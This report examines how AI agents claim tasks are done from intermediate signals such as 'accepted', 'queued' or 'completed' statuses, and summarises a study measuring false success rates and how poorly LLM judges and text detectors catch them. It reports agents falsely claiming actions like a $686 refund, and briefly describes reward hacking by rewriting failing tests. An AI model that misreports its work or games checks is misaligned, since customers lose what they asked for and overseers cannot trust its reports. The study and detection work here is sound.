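# When AI agents report success from internal proxies instead of real-world outcomes

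## What is the difference between a finished task and a sign that it is finished?

AI agents are programs in which a language model carries out tasks by operating other software. They issue refunds, book flights, change account settings and write code, usually for a person who sees little of the work and learns the outcome from the agent's closing message. Agents often report a task as done based only on a sign of completion, such as a server accepting a request, a job entering a queue or an item being checked off a to-do list. The intended result often follows anyway. When it does not, the user has a false report and no particular reason to doubt it.

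This problem is well known in other fields. Drug trials often measure a laboratory value instead of survival, and medical researchers have developed tests for when that substitution is safe.

### How an agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs surrounding software, called the harness. The harness gives the model the user's request and a list of tools, which are functions that do things like look up an order or issue a refund. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text with the tool's name and inputs. The harness runs the function and adds its output to the text the model reads next. The model then writes another call or, if it treats the task as complete, a final report to the user. This cycle is called the agent loop.

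According to Anthropic's guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an evaluation of "an agent" always covers the model and the harness together. Either one can cause a false report. The model may misread a tool's reply, or the harness may drop an error message before the model receives it.

The model gets all its information about the task as text through this loop, so it can check a warehouse or a bank account only through what a tool returns. Anthropic therefore distinguishes the transcript (the full record of calls, replies and messages) from the outcome (the final state of the environment). A flight-booking agent may end with the message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. WebArena, a set of test tasks for agents that use a web browser, makes the same distinction for shopping. It checks whether the agent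 placed an order, because a confirmation page does not prove that it did.

### A refund, from request to bank statement

Suppose a customer sends a pair of shoes back to an online shop and asks the shop's support agent for her $80 refund. The shop takes payments through Stripe, which processes cards and bank transfers for merchants. The refund goes through several stages between the agent's first step and the customer receiving her money.

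| Stage | What exists at that point | Can the agent observe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Request built | A tool call with the payment's identifier and the amount | Yes, the model wrote it |
| Request accepted | A refund record at Stripe | Yes, in the tool's reply |
| Queued | A refund waiting for the shop's funds or for a bank | Yes, if a tool looks up the status |
| Marked done | A tick in the agent's own task list | Yes, the agent put it there |
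| Settled by the bank | A completed transfer to the customer's bank or card issuer | Only indirectly, through later status updates |
| Money visible | A credit on the customer's statement, or the original charge gone from it | No |

The customer cares about the last row, the only one the agent cannot observe. The tick in the task list is the weakest evidence, because it records a change the agent made to its own notes and would look the same if Stripe had never received the request.

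A refund can pass one stage and fail at the next. Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments* explains that if the shop's available balance is too small, Stripe holds a card refund as pending until the balance is sufficient, while refunds to other payment methods fail. The credit appears roughly 5 to 10 business days after Stripe submits the request to the customer's bank or card issuer, but a closed account or a problem with the card can still stop it. The bank then returns the money to Stripe. This can take up to 30 days, and by then the conversation in which the agent reported success is long over.

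A status label can sound final before the task is finished, though how much a label guarantees varies between systems. On the Stripe dashboard, "Refunded" means that Stripe has initiated the refund. Stripe's *Understanding refund statuses* warns that the label "doesn't guarantee that the refund has landed on the customer's side". For refunds by bank transfer, the status becomes "succeeded" once Stripe expects the money to arrive. According to Stripe's *Refund bank transfer payments*, if the customer's bank returns the funds, for instance because of a typo in the account number, the status goes back to "requires_action" and Stripe emails the customer for corrected details.

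Neither the agent nor the shop can see whether the refund reaches the customer's account. According to Stripe's *Where is my customer's refund?*, a customer who sees no credit or adjustment after 10 business days should ask her bank. The shop can supply a reference number to help the bank trace a card refund, but that number may take up to seven business days to reach the shop. A refund issued soon after the purchase may also go through as a reversal, which removes the original charge from the statement instead of adding a credit. A customer who scans her statement for an incoming $80 would then wrongly conclude that the refund had failed.

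The agent can still report the refund accurately. Right after Stripe's reply, it could write that the shop has submitted an $80 refund and that the credit should appear within 5 to 10 business days. The same reply would not support the sentence "The money is back in your account," even if the money arrived the following week.

### Terms

The *external effect* is the change in the world that the user asked for, here the $80 arriving in the customer's account. An *intermediate state* is a recorded step on the way to it, such as accepted, queued, logged or marked done. A *completion signal* is whatever the agent, its software or its user takes as the sign that the task is finished. The same record is often both an intermediate state and a completion signal. "Refund accepted" is an intermediate state because it comes before the money arrives, and it becomes a completion signal only when somebody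 treats it as the end of the task.

*False success* is an agent's claim that it has completed a task when the state of the environment shows otherwise. The term comes from *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), a study of agents in simulated customer service and personal apps. In one example, an airline agent tells a customer that it has updated the reservation and sent a $686 refund to the card, but the database has no record of this. Advani contrasts false success with honest failure, in which the agent admits that it cannot complete the task or hands the customer over to a human. The task fails either way, but a customer who is told about the failure knows to try something else. The airline customer never gets the refund, and nobody investigates until the damage has built up.

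In these studies, "the environment" is a simulated company whose database a program can inspect. The simulation has no bank, so the database record is the final step. The same is true of a sample test for a refund agent that Anthropic offers as an illustration, which checks, among other things, that the support ticket is marked "resolved" and the refund "processed". In a live shop, those statuses would only show an intermediate state. Benchmarks of this kind can detect when an agent claims a refund that has no record, but not when a bank sends a refund back three weeks later, so their counts of false success leave out such cases.

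An *LLM judge* is a large language model (LLM) that developers use to decide whether another model's work succeeded. Judges can score open-ended work that a simple program cannot, but their verdicts may vary from run to run and need calibration against human graders. A judge that reads only the transcript has no more access to the bank than the agent had, because its only evidence is the tool replies and the agent's own account of them.

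In medicine, a *surrogate endpoint* is similar to a completion signal. The *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary from the Biomarker Working Group of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the National Institutes of Health, defines it as an endpoint that trials use in place of a direct measure of how a patient "feels, functions, or survives". According to FDA's *Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints*, trials use surrogates when the real outcome might take a very long time to study or when the benefit of improving the surrogate, as with blood pressure, is already well understood. Researchers expect a surrogate to predict a benefit that it does not itself measure, and they need clinical trials to show that this expectation holds. Stripe's "succeeded" is similar because it records an expectation that money will arrive.

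### The valve light at Three Mile Island

People mistook a command for its effect long before language models existed. Shortly after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, several water pumps stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened, as designed, to let off steam and water. Thirteen seconds into the accident, the pressure had fallen enough for the valve to close, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel led the operators to assume that it had shut.

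The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the control room's light for the relief valve showed only that the valve had been sent the signal to close, not whether it had closed. The operators relied on the light, and cooling water drained from the reactor for 2 hours and 22 minutes before someone closed a backup valve. In the first 100 minutes, the system lost about 32,000 gallons, more than a third of its capacity, through the stuck valve and a drain line that the operators had opened. The light had been added as a remedy after the relief valve stuck open in an incident a year earlier.

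Better, independent evidence from the valve's drain pipe contradicted the light. One of the plant's emergency procedures listed a pipe temperature of 200°F as a sign that the valve was open, and that morning the pipe reached 285°F. The shift supervisor attributed the reading to heat left over from the valve's normal opening a little earlier. The crew also had a reason to discount the reading, because a valve there had been leaking slightly for some time and they were used to a warm pipe.

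The light was one of several causes. The President's Commission also faulted the operators' training and the plant's written procedures. The operators were afraid of overfilling the system, so they cut the flow of emergency cooling water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve open, if they had left the flow alone. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) addressed the problem with the light in *Task II.D*, which required plants to give their control rooms an indication of the actual position of relief and safety valves.

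The light accurately recorded the command. People mistakenly took it to show the state of the valve, just as a merchant might take "Refunded" to mean that the money had reached the customer's bank account. An agent adds a further step by turning "request accepted" into a fluent sentence about the world, and the user receives that sentence without the signal behind it. The operators could compare their light with a drain-pipe temperature, but the customer in the refund example has only her bank statement, which for the first several days would look the same whether or not the refund was on its way.

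### Invented facts, deception and tricked tests

False success is easy to confuse with other failures of AI systems, such as hallucination, in which the system invents a fact. For example, an agent might tell the customer that the shop accepts returns for 90 days when its policy allows 30. The return policy existed before the conversation began, and nothing the agent did could have made the claim true. Advani accepts that one can view false success as a hallucination about task completion, but one triggered by the agent's own tool outputs and the state of the environment. Reading the policy document is enough to expose the invented rule, but detecting a false success requires checking the state of the world after the action.

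A false statement is deliberate deception only if the speaker believes it is false and aims to mislead. Advani identifies false successes in customer service by comparing the agent's closing message with the benchmark's verdict on the final state, but this comparison doesn't show why the model wrote the message. The model could have misread a tool reply or tried to hide a failure, and the customer would be missing her $80 either way. The rest of this report therefore judges claims of success against the state of the world. Determining intent takes other evidence, starting with the information the model had when it wrote the claim.

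An agent can also pass a test by a trick, which is a form of reward hacking. A coding agent that rewrites a failing test so that broken code passes has corrupted the check, whereas in a false success the check works and shows that the task failed, even though the agent reported success. Advani similarly distinguishes false success from "corrupt success", a term from Cao and colleagues (2026) for runs that earn a benchmark's reward through improper means, such as skipping a required policy check. No single run can be both, because false successes by definition earn no reward.

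If a coding agent outside a benchmark rewrites a test to make it pass and then tells its user that the bug is gone, the claim is false, but the rewritten test supports it. Checks can also reject a good solution. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task from τ2-bench, a collection of simulated customer-service problems, in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that led to a better solution for the user. The model failed the test because the test compared the final state of the database with the state its designers expected, and they had not anticipated the loophole.

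## What do "accepted", "queued" and "sent" prove?

An agent's main evidence that an action worked is the reply from the system it called. Often that reply is an *acknowledgement*, which confirms that the system has received or accepted the request but doesn't show whether the request had any effect. Published standards define many such replies in detail, and their guarantees range from only a record of the request to a notice if something goes wrong later.

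### Web requests

Agents' tools mostly reach other systems over HTTP, the protocol of the web, and every reply carries a three-digit status code. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), the current standard, defines code 200 as "OK", meaning that the request succeeded. When a request submits data for processing, the body of the reply describes the result, which can be an error. For example, when an attempt to post a message fails, Slack, a workplace chat service, commonly returns code 200 with the field "ok" set to false in the body. A harness that checks only the status code would record the message as posted.

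Code 202, "Accepted", proves less. *202 Accepted* reprints the standard's definition, under which the server has accepted the request but has not finished processing it and may never act on it. The standard describes the code as "intentionally noncommittal". The code suits work such as a daily batch job, where the client cannot keep a connection open until the job finishes. A shop's server might accept a refund request at noon and reject it in the nightly run because the order is too old. HTTP has no way to send a second status code later, so the server should provide a link where the client can check the job's progress. The agent learns of the rejection only if its harness follows that link.

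Ordinary code can also report attempts as results. In *The model will tell you it worked when it didn't*, Leth (2026) describes a feature on Leth's own website that notifies search engines when a page changes. The feature reported how many pages it had tried to submit as the number submitted, while the receiving service was rejecting all of them. Leth discovered this only while looking for something else. Around the same time, a tool for emptying the site's page cache returned a success message even for pages that did not exist, because the message confirmed only that the tool had issued the instruction. Leth's notes for that quarter contained three features with this defect. One developer's notes cannot show how common the defect is, but they show that the fault can lie in the software an agent uses. An agent that called such a tool would receive a plausible number and no sign of the rejections.

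### Email and message queues

Acceptance is a stronger commitment in email, where servers exchange messages using SMTP, the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol. When a server replies "250 OK" after receiving a message's content, it accepts responsibility for delivering the message or relaying it to another server. According to the internet standard RFC 1123, reprinted in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Reliable Mail Receipt*, the server must not then lose the message for a frivolous reason, such as a crash or a predictable shortage of resources. If delivery fails, it must mail a notification, usually known as a bounce message. *SMTP Delivery Status Notifications* (Moore, 1996) likewise describes the server's commitment as either delivering the message or notifying the sender that delivery has failed.

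The bounce can come much later than the 250. IETF's *SMTP* (2025), a draft revision of the standard, explains that a message may pass through several relays on its way to the recipient. The sender's 250 covers only the first handover. Under the rules in Klensin's *SMTP* (2008), a relay that cannot reach the next server keeps trying, generally for at least four to five days. An agent that reported "email sent" has finished its run long before the bounce reaches the sender's mailbox. Some messages also disappear without a bounce. Wormly's *250 OK Response*, a vendor's help page, warns that a spam filter may block an accepted message before the recipient sees it.

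Large systems often place a message queue between the program that sends a request and the program that carries it out. *Consumer Acknowledgements and Publisher Confirms*, part of the documentation for the widely used queueing system RabbitMQ, describes two separate acknowledgements. RabbitMQ sends a "publisher confirm" to the sender once it has taken charge of a message. If the message must survive a restart, RabbitMQ saves it to disk first. The program that carries out the work sends its own acknowledgement to RabbitMQ, and the sender never sees it. "Queued" therefore proves only that a request is waiting, and the sender can receive that status even if the program that should process the request has been down for a week.

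A publisher confirm from RabbitMQ does not prove that the message reached a queue. If the message's address matches no queue, for example because of a typo, RabbitMQ still confirms the message and by default discards it. If the sender has marked the message as "mandatory", RabbitMQ returns it to the sender before confirming it.

### Payments

ISO 20022, the international standard for financial messages, has separate status codes for the steps between accepting a payment and settling it. ACTC means that a payment instruction has passed technical validation. ACSP means that the bank has accepted the payment for execution and that settlement is in progress. ACSC means that settlement on the payer's account is complete, and ACCC means the same for the recipient's account.

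An ACSC message ("settlement completed") does not prove that the recipient has the money, though a payer could easily read it that way. The recipient's bank may still find that the account is closed and send the payment back, for which ISO 20022 has a separate return message. ACCC comes much closer to showing that the recipient has the money, but the payer sees it only if the recipient's bank reports it and the banks in between pass it on. Even then, the recipient's bank may agree to return the money if the payer's bank asks for it back, for example because the payment was a duplicate.

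### The end-to-end argument

Making every step reliable is not enough to solve the problem, as Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark explained in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), a paper on where to put safeguards in a computer network.

Their main example is copying a file from computer A's disk to computer B's. A program on A reads the file and passes it to the network in small packets. The network carries the packets to B, where another program collects them and writes the file to disk. A's disk may return wrong data, software on either machine may make a mistake while copying, or a memory chip may briefly malfunction. The network may lose or alter a packet, and either computer may crash partway through.

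A more reliable network addresses only some of these threats. Saltzer, Reed and Clark propose a check at the end instead. A stores the file with a checksum, a short number computed from the file's contents that almost always changes if they change. After the transfer, B reads its new copy back from disk, computes the checksum again and sends it to A. If the numbers differ, A restarts the transfer. The check catches an error at any stage of the transfer, and a careful file-transfer program needs it even if the network never loses a packet.

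Checks along the way still save time. Suppose a network loses one packet in a hundred, and a program resends the whole file whenever anything is missing. A file of 1,000 packets would arrive complete only about once in 23,000 attempts. Resending only the missing packets makes the transfer practical, but the program still has to compare the copies at the end.

The paper also reports a case at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where gateway computers connected several local networks. The system verified a checksum each time a packet travelled from one gateway to the next, so programmers assumed that the network was reliable. They did not realise that data was unprotected inside a gateway. One gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes it copied. The checksums did not catch the swaps, because the damage happened between one check and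 the next. Over time, people repeatedly sent the source files of an operating system through this gateway, and some became corrupted. Their owners had to compare them by hand with old printed listings and correct them.

Saltzer, Reed and Clark apply the same reasoning to acknowledgements. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, returned a signal whenever it delivered a message to the destination computer. But the sending application usually needs to know whether the other side acted on the message. Only the receiving application can confirm that, because something can go wrong between delivery and action.

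The $80 refund ends in the customer's account, which the shop cannot see. The file-transfer solution therefore only partly applies, because it relies on B to read its copy back and report to A. The shop can check the refund only as far as it can observe, and after that it depends on the customer.

### The Two Generals problem

Even when the other end replies, communication has a limit. Eralp Akkoyunlu, Kattamuri Ekanadham and Richard Huber described it in 1975 with a story about two groups of gangsters, which the computer scientist Jim Gray retold in 1978 with two generals. In Gray's version, two armies camp on hills on either side of a valley held by their enemy. They win only if they attack together, and the generals can communicate only through messengers, whom the enemy may capture.

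The first general sends a message proposing to attack at dawn, but will not attack without knowing that it arrived. The second general receives it and sends a confirmation, but cannot know whether the confirmation arrived. The first general could acknowledge the confirmation, but would then not know whether the acknowledgment arrived.

More messages cannot fix this. Suppose some finite exchange guarantees a joint attack, and take the shortest one that does. It must work even if the enemy captures the messenger carrying the last message. The sender of that message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so the recipient must attack even if it never comes. The last message is therefore unnecessary, and a shorter exchange would work, which contradicts the assumption that this one was the shortest.

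The result rules out guaranteed agreement between the two sides, but one side can still learn that its message arrived. A general learns this from a confirmation, and an agent learns it from Stripe's reply to its request.

If no reply comes, either the refund request got lost, or Stripe created the refund and the reply got lost. The two cases look the same to the agent. Sending the request again could pay the customer $160, and giving up could leave her with nothing.

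### Timeouts, retries and reconciliation

A *timeout* is a limit on how long a program waits for a reply. Reaching it does not prove that the action failed, so an agent that reports "the refund did not go through" after a timeout is making an unsupported claim. Software cannot remove this uncertainty, but it can reduce the harm from a wrong guess.

The usual response to a timeout is to retry, which is safe if the action is *idempotent*, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a delivery address is idempotent, but paying out $80 is not unless the system can recognise the second request as a repeat. It can do this with an *idempotency key*, a unique label that the client creates before its first attempt and sends again with each retry. Stripe saves the first result under the key and returns it for later requests with the same key, or returns an error if the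 request details have changed.

The key helps only if it stays the same across attempts. If the harness generates a new key for every tool call and the model repeats the call after a timeout, Stripe receives what looks like a second refund request. Stripe may also remove keys once they are at least 24 hours old. Even when the key works, the retry returns the original reply, which confirms that Stripe accepted the refund once but doesn't show whether the money arrived.

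*Reconciliation* is a later comparison of records that different parties keep, such as a shop's list of refunds and its bank and Stripe statements. It can catch a refund that the agent reported but never requested, a duplicate, or money that a bank returned weeks later. It happens after the customer has heard that the refund is on its way, so it limits how long a false report goes unnoticed but cannot prevent one. It may also miss a credit that never reached the customer's account if neither statement covers that account.

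### Task states in agent protocols

Two open standards define task statuses for agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) covers how an agent uses tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) covers how one agent delegates work to another. Google published A2A in April 2025, and version 1.0 was finalized on 12 March 2026, according to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). In MCP, a server can respond to a slow tool call with a task identifier, which the client uses to check the task's status. The specification's July 2026 version moved this feature into an official extension, according to its list of changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

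| Situation | MCP tasks extension | A2A 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Task received | No separate state | submitted |
| Work under way | working | working |
| Waiting for the client | input_required | input_required or auth_required |
| Ended normally | completed | completed |
| Ended in an error | failed, for protocol errors only | failed |
| Stopped early | cancelled | canceled |
| Agent declined the task | No separate state | rejected |
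| State unknown | No separate state | unspecified |

In MCP, a task can be marked "completed" even though its tool call failed. *Tasks Extension* (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026) reserves "failed" for errors in the protocol's own message exchange. If the tool runs and returns an error, the server must mark the task "completed" and put the error in its result. In one example, the status is "completed" while the result contains the text "Failed to process request: invalid input" and an error flag set to true. The purpose is to keep protocol faults separate from other faults, and software can still detect the error if it reads the result as well as the status.

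Under the previous version's rules (Model Context Protocol, 2025), a tool result with the error flag set belonged under "failed" rather than "completed". Vaswani (2026), in *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension*, lists the clearer separation of errors among the changes. A developer who carries over the old meaning of "completed" would now count failed tool calls as successes. The official software kit's wording is also confusing. Model Context Protocol's *Class CompletedTaskResult* describes a task that "has completed successfully" and then notes that this includes results with the error flag. By contrast, Google's Fleet Engine, a system for tracking deliveries and vehicles, gives a closed task a separate outcome that can be "succeeded" or "failed".

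A completed MCP task with no error flag shows only what the tool returned. If a refund tool's job is to create a Stripe refund, the task can correctly reach "completed" days before the money arrives. The protocol has no general way to determine what effect the user wanted.

A2A's "completed" status sounds more definite. Google Cloud's reference for the protocol, *Package lf.a2a.v1*, defines it as a task that "has finished successfully", but the agent doing the work decides whether it has. The A2A specification lets agents cooperate without access to each other's internal state, memory or tools, so the delegating agent may be unable to see how the work was done. In sample code that Ghumare presents, the remote agent runs its program, attaches the result and sets the status to "completed" with the message "Done!". This is a minimal teaching example with little to check, but a real refund agent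 could follow the same pattern and report an unsupported claim as a status that another agent treats as fact.

An acknowledged cancellation proves even less. An MCP server must acknowledge a request to cancel, but Chang and McCaffrey specify that it need not stop the work, so the task may still finish normally. The client may delete everything it stored about the task as soon as it sends the request. If a user asks an agent to stop a batch of payments, the agent could receive the acknowledgement, report that the batch has stopped and never see that the payments went out. In the earlier version, a cancelled task had to keep that status even if its work continued to completion.

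A "failed" status doesn't prove that nothing happened, either. MCP tasks can have a time limit, after which the server may mark them as failed. If a payment went through just before the limit, its task could still be marked as failed, and an agent that started over would pay twice.

Retries are awkward in both protocols because the server creates the task identifier. *MCP's new Tasks primitive formalizes the handoff problem*, a TinyFish newsletter article on the earlier MCP version, points out that a client that loses the first reply has no identifier and cannot retry without risking a duplicate. The new extension still works this way and has removed the method for listing tasks, so the client cannot find the lost task through the protocol. A tool could still accept its own idempotency key to detect duplicates. The A2A specification allows an agent to detect duplicates by message identifier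 but does not require it.

A task that one of these protocols marks as finished also usually stays finished. A completed A2A task accepts no further messages, and the 2025 version of MCP prohibited tasks from leaving the "completed" status. But a bank refund at Stripe can lose its "succeeded" status. If that happens after an agent's refund task has closed, the customer has to be told another way, such as through a new task.

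### Green ticks on scheduled runs

Developers also schedule agents to run with nobody watching, for example on GitHub Actions, a service that runs programs automatically and displays a green tick beside a successful run. GitHub's page *Setting exit codes for actions* explains that the service sets this status from the program's exit code, a number the program returns when it stops. Zero means success, and any other number means failure.

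By convention, a program that stops normally returns zero. Suppose a nightly agent has to email 50 invoices, the mail service rejects them all, and the agent writes a report explaining the problem before it exits. The run still gets a green tick unless the developer has written code that checks whether the invoices were sent and returns a nonzero number if they weren't. An owner who looks only at the tick will believe the invoices went out, even though the agent reported the failure honestly.

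## How often do agents claim effects that never happened, and do automated judges notice?

In June 2026, Advani used 9,876 runs in simulated companies to measure how often agents claim a success that never happened, and then tested whether other language models detected the false claims.

### Three kinds of failed run

The runs come from the public leaderboard of τ²-bench, which simulates the support desks of an airline, an online shop and a phone company. One language model plays the customer while the model under test plays the support agent (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025, *τ²-Bench*). The agent has a written policy to follow and tools that read and change the company's records. When the conversation ends, a program gives the run a reward of 1 if it meets the task's conditions and 0 otherwise.

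Advani collected runs by eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models passed 8,146 runs and failed 1,730. Advani used the agent's closing message to sort the failures into false successes, honest failures and ambiguous cases, where the message fit both descriptions or neither. A run that ended with the agent still asking for permission to proceed counted as an honest failure.

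| Company | Runs | Failed runs | False success, share of failures | Honest failure, share of failures | Ambiguous, share of failures | False success, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% | 10% |
| Online shop | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% | 10% |
| Phone company | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% | 0.4% |
| All three | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 21% | 6% |

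False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures, 30–35% of those of the two Claude models, roughly 40–50% of those of the Gemini models and GLM-5, and 79% of those of Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Advani found that in its false successes, this reasoning contained arguments that the action should have worked but no check of whether it had. One model is not enough to show that reasoning makes false reports more common, but this result does show that reasoning does not reliably prevent them.

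### What share of success claims is false?

Far fewer than half of the shop agents' success messages were false, although the phrase "47% of failures" could suggest otherwise. The agents failed only 17.5% of the 9,876 runs, and the 616 false successes are 36% of those failures but 6.2% of all runs.

The share of success claims that are false matters most to a customer who has just read "your refund has been processed". Advani classified the closing messages of failed runs only, so this share can only be estimated. If every rewarded run ended with a claim of success, there were 8,146 true claims and 616 false ones, which means about 7% were false. Counting the 361 ambiguous messages as false claims would raise this to about 11%. The share would also be higher if some rewarded runs ended without a claim.

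A comparison between models can reverse depending on whether false success reports are counted as a share of failures or of all runs. Suppose one model fails 5 runs in 100 and falsely reports success in 80% of those failures, while another fails 40 in 100 and falsely reports success in 15% of them. The first model looks far less honest when it fails, but it misleads customers in 4 of 100 runs and the second does so in 6, because the second fails more often.

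Even at a 6% rate, a support desk that handles 1,000 requests a day would give about 60 customers a false confirmation.

### AppWorld

Advani repeated the count on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps for email, calendars, payments, music and shopping. The agents write code that calls the apps, and programs test whether the apps' data changed as the task required. At the end, an agent can report "success" or "fail" in a status field, so no one has to interpret a closing message.

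The data contain 8,190 published runs by four models that were current in 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, in four kinds of harness. Advani excluded the runs from two harnesses because their agents never recorded "fail", and also excluded runs that stopped without any status. Among the remaining failed runs, agents recorded "success" in 1,425 and "fail" in 454, a false success rate of 75.8%. The rate ranged from 67% for Llama 3 to 89% for DeepSeekCoder.

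Agents in the two remaining harnesses recorded "success" 2,014 times, and 1,425 of those claims (71%) were false. The corresponding estimate for τ²-bench is 7%. Much of the difference arises because the older models completed few AppWorld tasks. The 71% is therefore a poor guide to current agents, but it shows that success messages are unreliable when agents attempt tasks beyond their ability.

False success was more common on AppWorld's easiest tasks (88% of failures with a stated verdict) than on its hardest (70%), and more common with the music app Spotify (94.5%) than with Amazon (65.2%). Advani suggests that many music tasks mostly involve looking things up, so an agent can plausibly claim to be done without having changed anything, whereas an Amazon order requires a definite action. On easy tasks, agents that falsely claimed success averaged 23 calls to the apps, compared with 37 for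 agents that admitted failure.

### Doubts about the labels

Advani labels τ²-bench runs with a program that searches the agent's closing message for claims of success, such as "successfully" or "all set", and for admissions such as "I cannot" or "transferred to a human". Because "has been" counts as a claim of success, the program would label a refusal such as "This order has been delivered and is no longer eligible for cancellation" as a false success. Human reviewers read 200 failed runs and confirmed 92 of the 100 that the program had labelled as false successes, so the phrase list works well overall despite such mistakes.

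A more serious problem is that a reward of 0 does not show which part of a task went wrong. According to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), airline and shop runs must pass two checks, one on the final database and one on whether the agent told the customer everything required. Suppose a customer asks the agent to cancel an order and state the refund amount. The agent cancels the order and writes "Your order has been cancelled" but leaves out the amount. The run earns no reward and its closing message contains a success phrase, so Advani's method counts it as a false success, even though the order was cancelled as the agent said.

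The simulated customer can cause the same mismatch. Barres and colleagues reviewed conversations by hand and found that errors by the customer model ruled out success in 13% of airline conversations, 12% of shop conversations and 6% of phone-company conversations. If the customer model asks for the wrong flight, the agent may book it and truthfully say so, but the run still fails. Advani's reviewers saw the full runs, but their task was to classify how the agent closed the conversation. Their agreement with the program is good evidence that the agent claimed success, but weaker evidence that the claimed action never happened. The 616 probably include some true statements about partly completed tasks.

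In AppWorld, the agent states whether it completed the whole task, so identifying a success claim doesn't depend on particular phrases. The same pattern appears there, so false success is unlikely to be a product of Advani's word list.

The phone company's 3% is the most hopeful figure in the study and also the hardest to interpret. In those tasks, the customer model has its own tools. It can restart its simulated phone, switch off airplane mode and test whether mobile data works, so it can check an agent's claim that the problem is fixed. Advani suggests that independent checking may reduce false success, but treats this as a hypothesis because τ²-bench has only one company where the customer can check, with 15 false successes.

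The phone-company tasks also differ in that the reward depends only on the final state of the phone and the account, so leaving out a piece of information cannot turn a true claim into a "false success". The phrase list has many phrases about refunds, bookings and orders, and may miss a false "your data should work now". Missed phrases alone cannot explain the gap, since counting every ambiguous phone-company message as a false claim would raise the share to only about 21% of failures, less than half the airline's. A fair test would run the same tasks with and without a customer who can check the result.

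### Language models as judges

Many developers use an LLM judge to look for failed runs, because a live system has no answer key. Advani tested five judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Advani gave each judge 295 τ²-bench runs, split roughly equally between false successes, true successes and honest failures, and asked for a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task, along with a confidence level. Advani then turned each answer into a score that is higher when the judge rates failure as more likely.

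The study measures the scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true success, with ties counting as half. A judge that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. A score below 0.5 means the judge tends to find true successes more suspicious than false ones.

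Advani tried five prompts. Three gave the judge either the whole conversation, the conversation without its closing message, or only the customer's requests and the tools' inputs and outputs. The other two asked the judge to work through a checklist or go through the conversation turn by turn. The best combination of judge and prompt was Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message, which scored 0.640. GPT-4o ranged from 0.458 to 0.545. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which reason at length before answering, scored no higher than 0.573.

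The agent's closing message seems to contribute to the judges' errors. Hiding it raised the scores of four of the five judges, including Sonnet's, which rose from 0.576 to 0.640. Three of the judges also gave honest failures higher suspicion scores than runs whose closing message claimed success, by an average of 0.27 to 0.36 points. Some gap is reasonable, since an agent's admission of failure is good evidence that it failed. But the judges could barely tell false claims of success from true ones, so they were trusting those claims too much.

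Three judges also received the task's specification, including the list of actions the agent should have taken. Sonnet then scored 0.632. Advani compares this with Sonnet's 0.640 without the closing message and concludes that the judges had enough information but failed to use it. But the judges received the specification along with the whole conversation, so the
matching comparison is with Sonnet's 0.576 for the whole conversation alone. The specification therefore helped Sonnet a little, as it did GPT-4o (from 0.488 to 0.529), though both remained far from reliable.

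Advani's AppWorld test of the judges cannot show whether they noticed the failures. It asked them to separate false successes from honest failures, but both kinds of run had failed, so a perfect judge would answer "not completed" every time and score about 0.5. The best judge scored 0.54.

*Willful Disobedience* (2026) presents AgentPex, another transcript checker, which compares a run with rules drawn from the agent's instructions. It also had limited success on τ²-bench, where one of its scores predicted which runs had failed with an AUROC of 0.680. That test covered failures of every kind, so the figure is not directly comparable with Advani's.

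Advani's strongest judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5. A newer model might do better, but it would still have only the transcript as evidence.

### Simple text detectors

Advani also trained much simpler programs to find false successes. One type counts the words and two-word phrases in a run, gives less weight to those that appear in most runs, and learns which ones tend to accompany false claims. A program of this type reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on τ²-bench tasks outside its training data. A neural network with 184 million parameters did no better. The word-counting program takes about a millisecond per run, while a call to an LLM judge takes about four seconds.

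Every run labeled a false success contains a phrase from Advani's list, so a detector could score well just by learning the list. The detector's most useful features do include "has been" and "successfully". To test for this problem, Advani trained on everything except the closing message. The AUROC was 0.924, compared with 0.934 for the closing message alone, so the rest of the conversation evidently contains useful clues too. Both figures come from a random split of the runs, in which the same task can appear in both training and testing.

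The detectors transfer poorly between businesses. When Advani trained a detector on airline runs and tested it on shop runs, or the reverse, it scored 0.67 to 0.70. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new business, the simplest detector's score recovered to between 0.79 and 0.83. A company would therefore have to verify some outcomes directly before it could use the detector.

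On AppWorld, the detector reached 0.95 using only the sequence of calls to the apps, but this score does not measure how well it separates false claims of success from true ones, which is what a company would want. The runs Advani used there were all failures, so the detector learned to tell failed runs with the status "success" from failed runs with the status "fail", a distinction the status field already records.

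For τ²-bench, Advani also estimated how the detector would perform if a company had people review the most suspicious 10% of runs. It would catch 72% of false successes, and half of the runs it flagged would be false successes. In 1,000 runs with 70 false successes, reviewers would read 100 runs, find about 50 false successes and miss about 20. The detector is useful for deciding which runs to check first, but too unreliable for correcting or reversing anything automatically.

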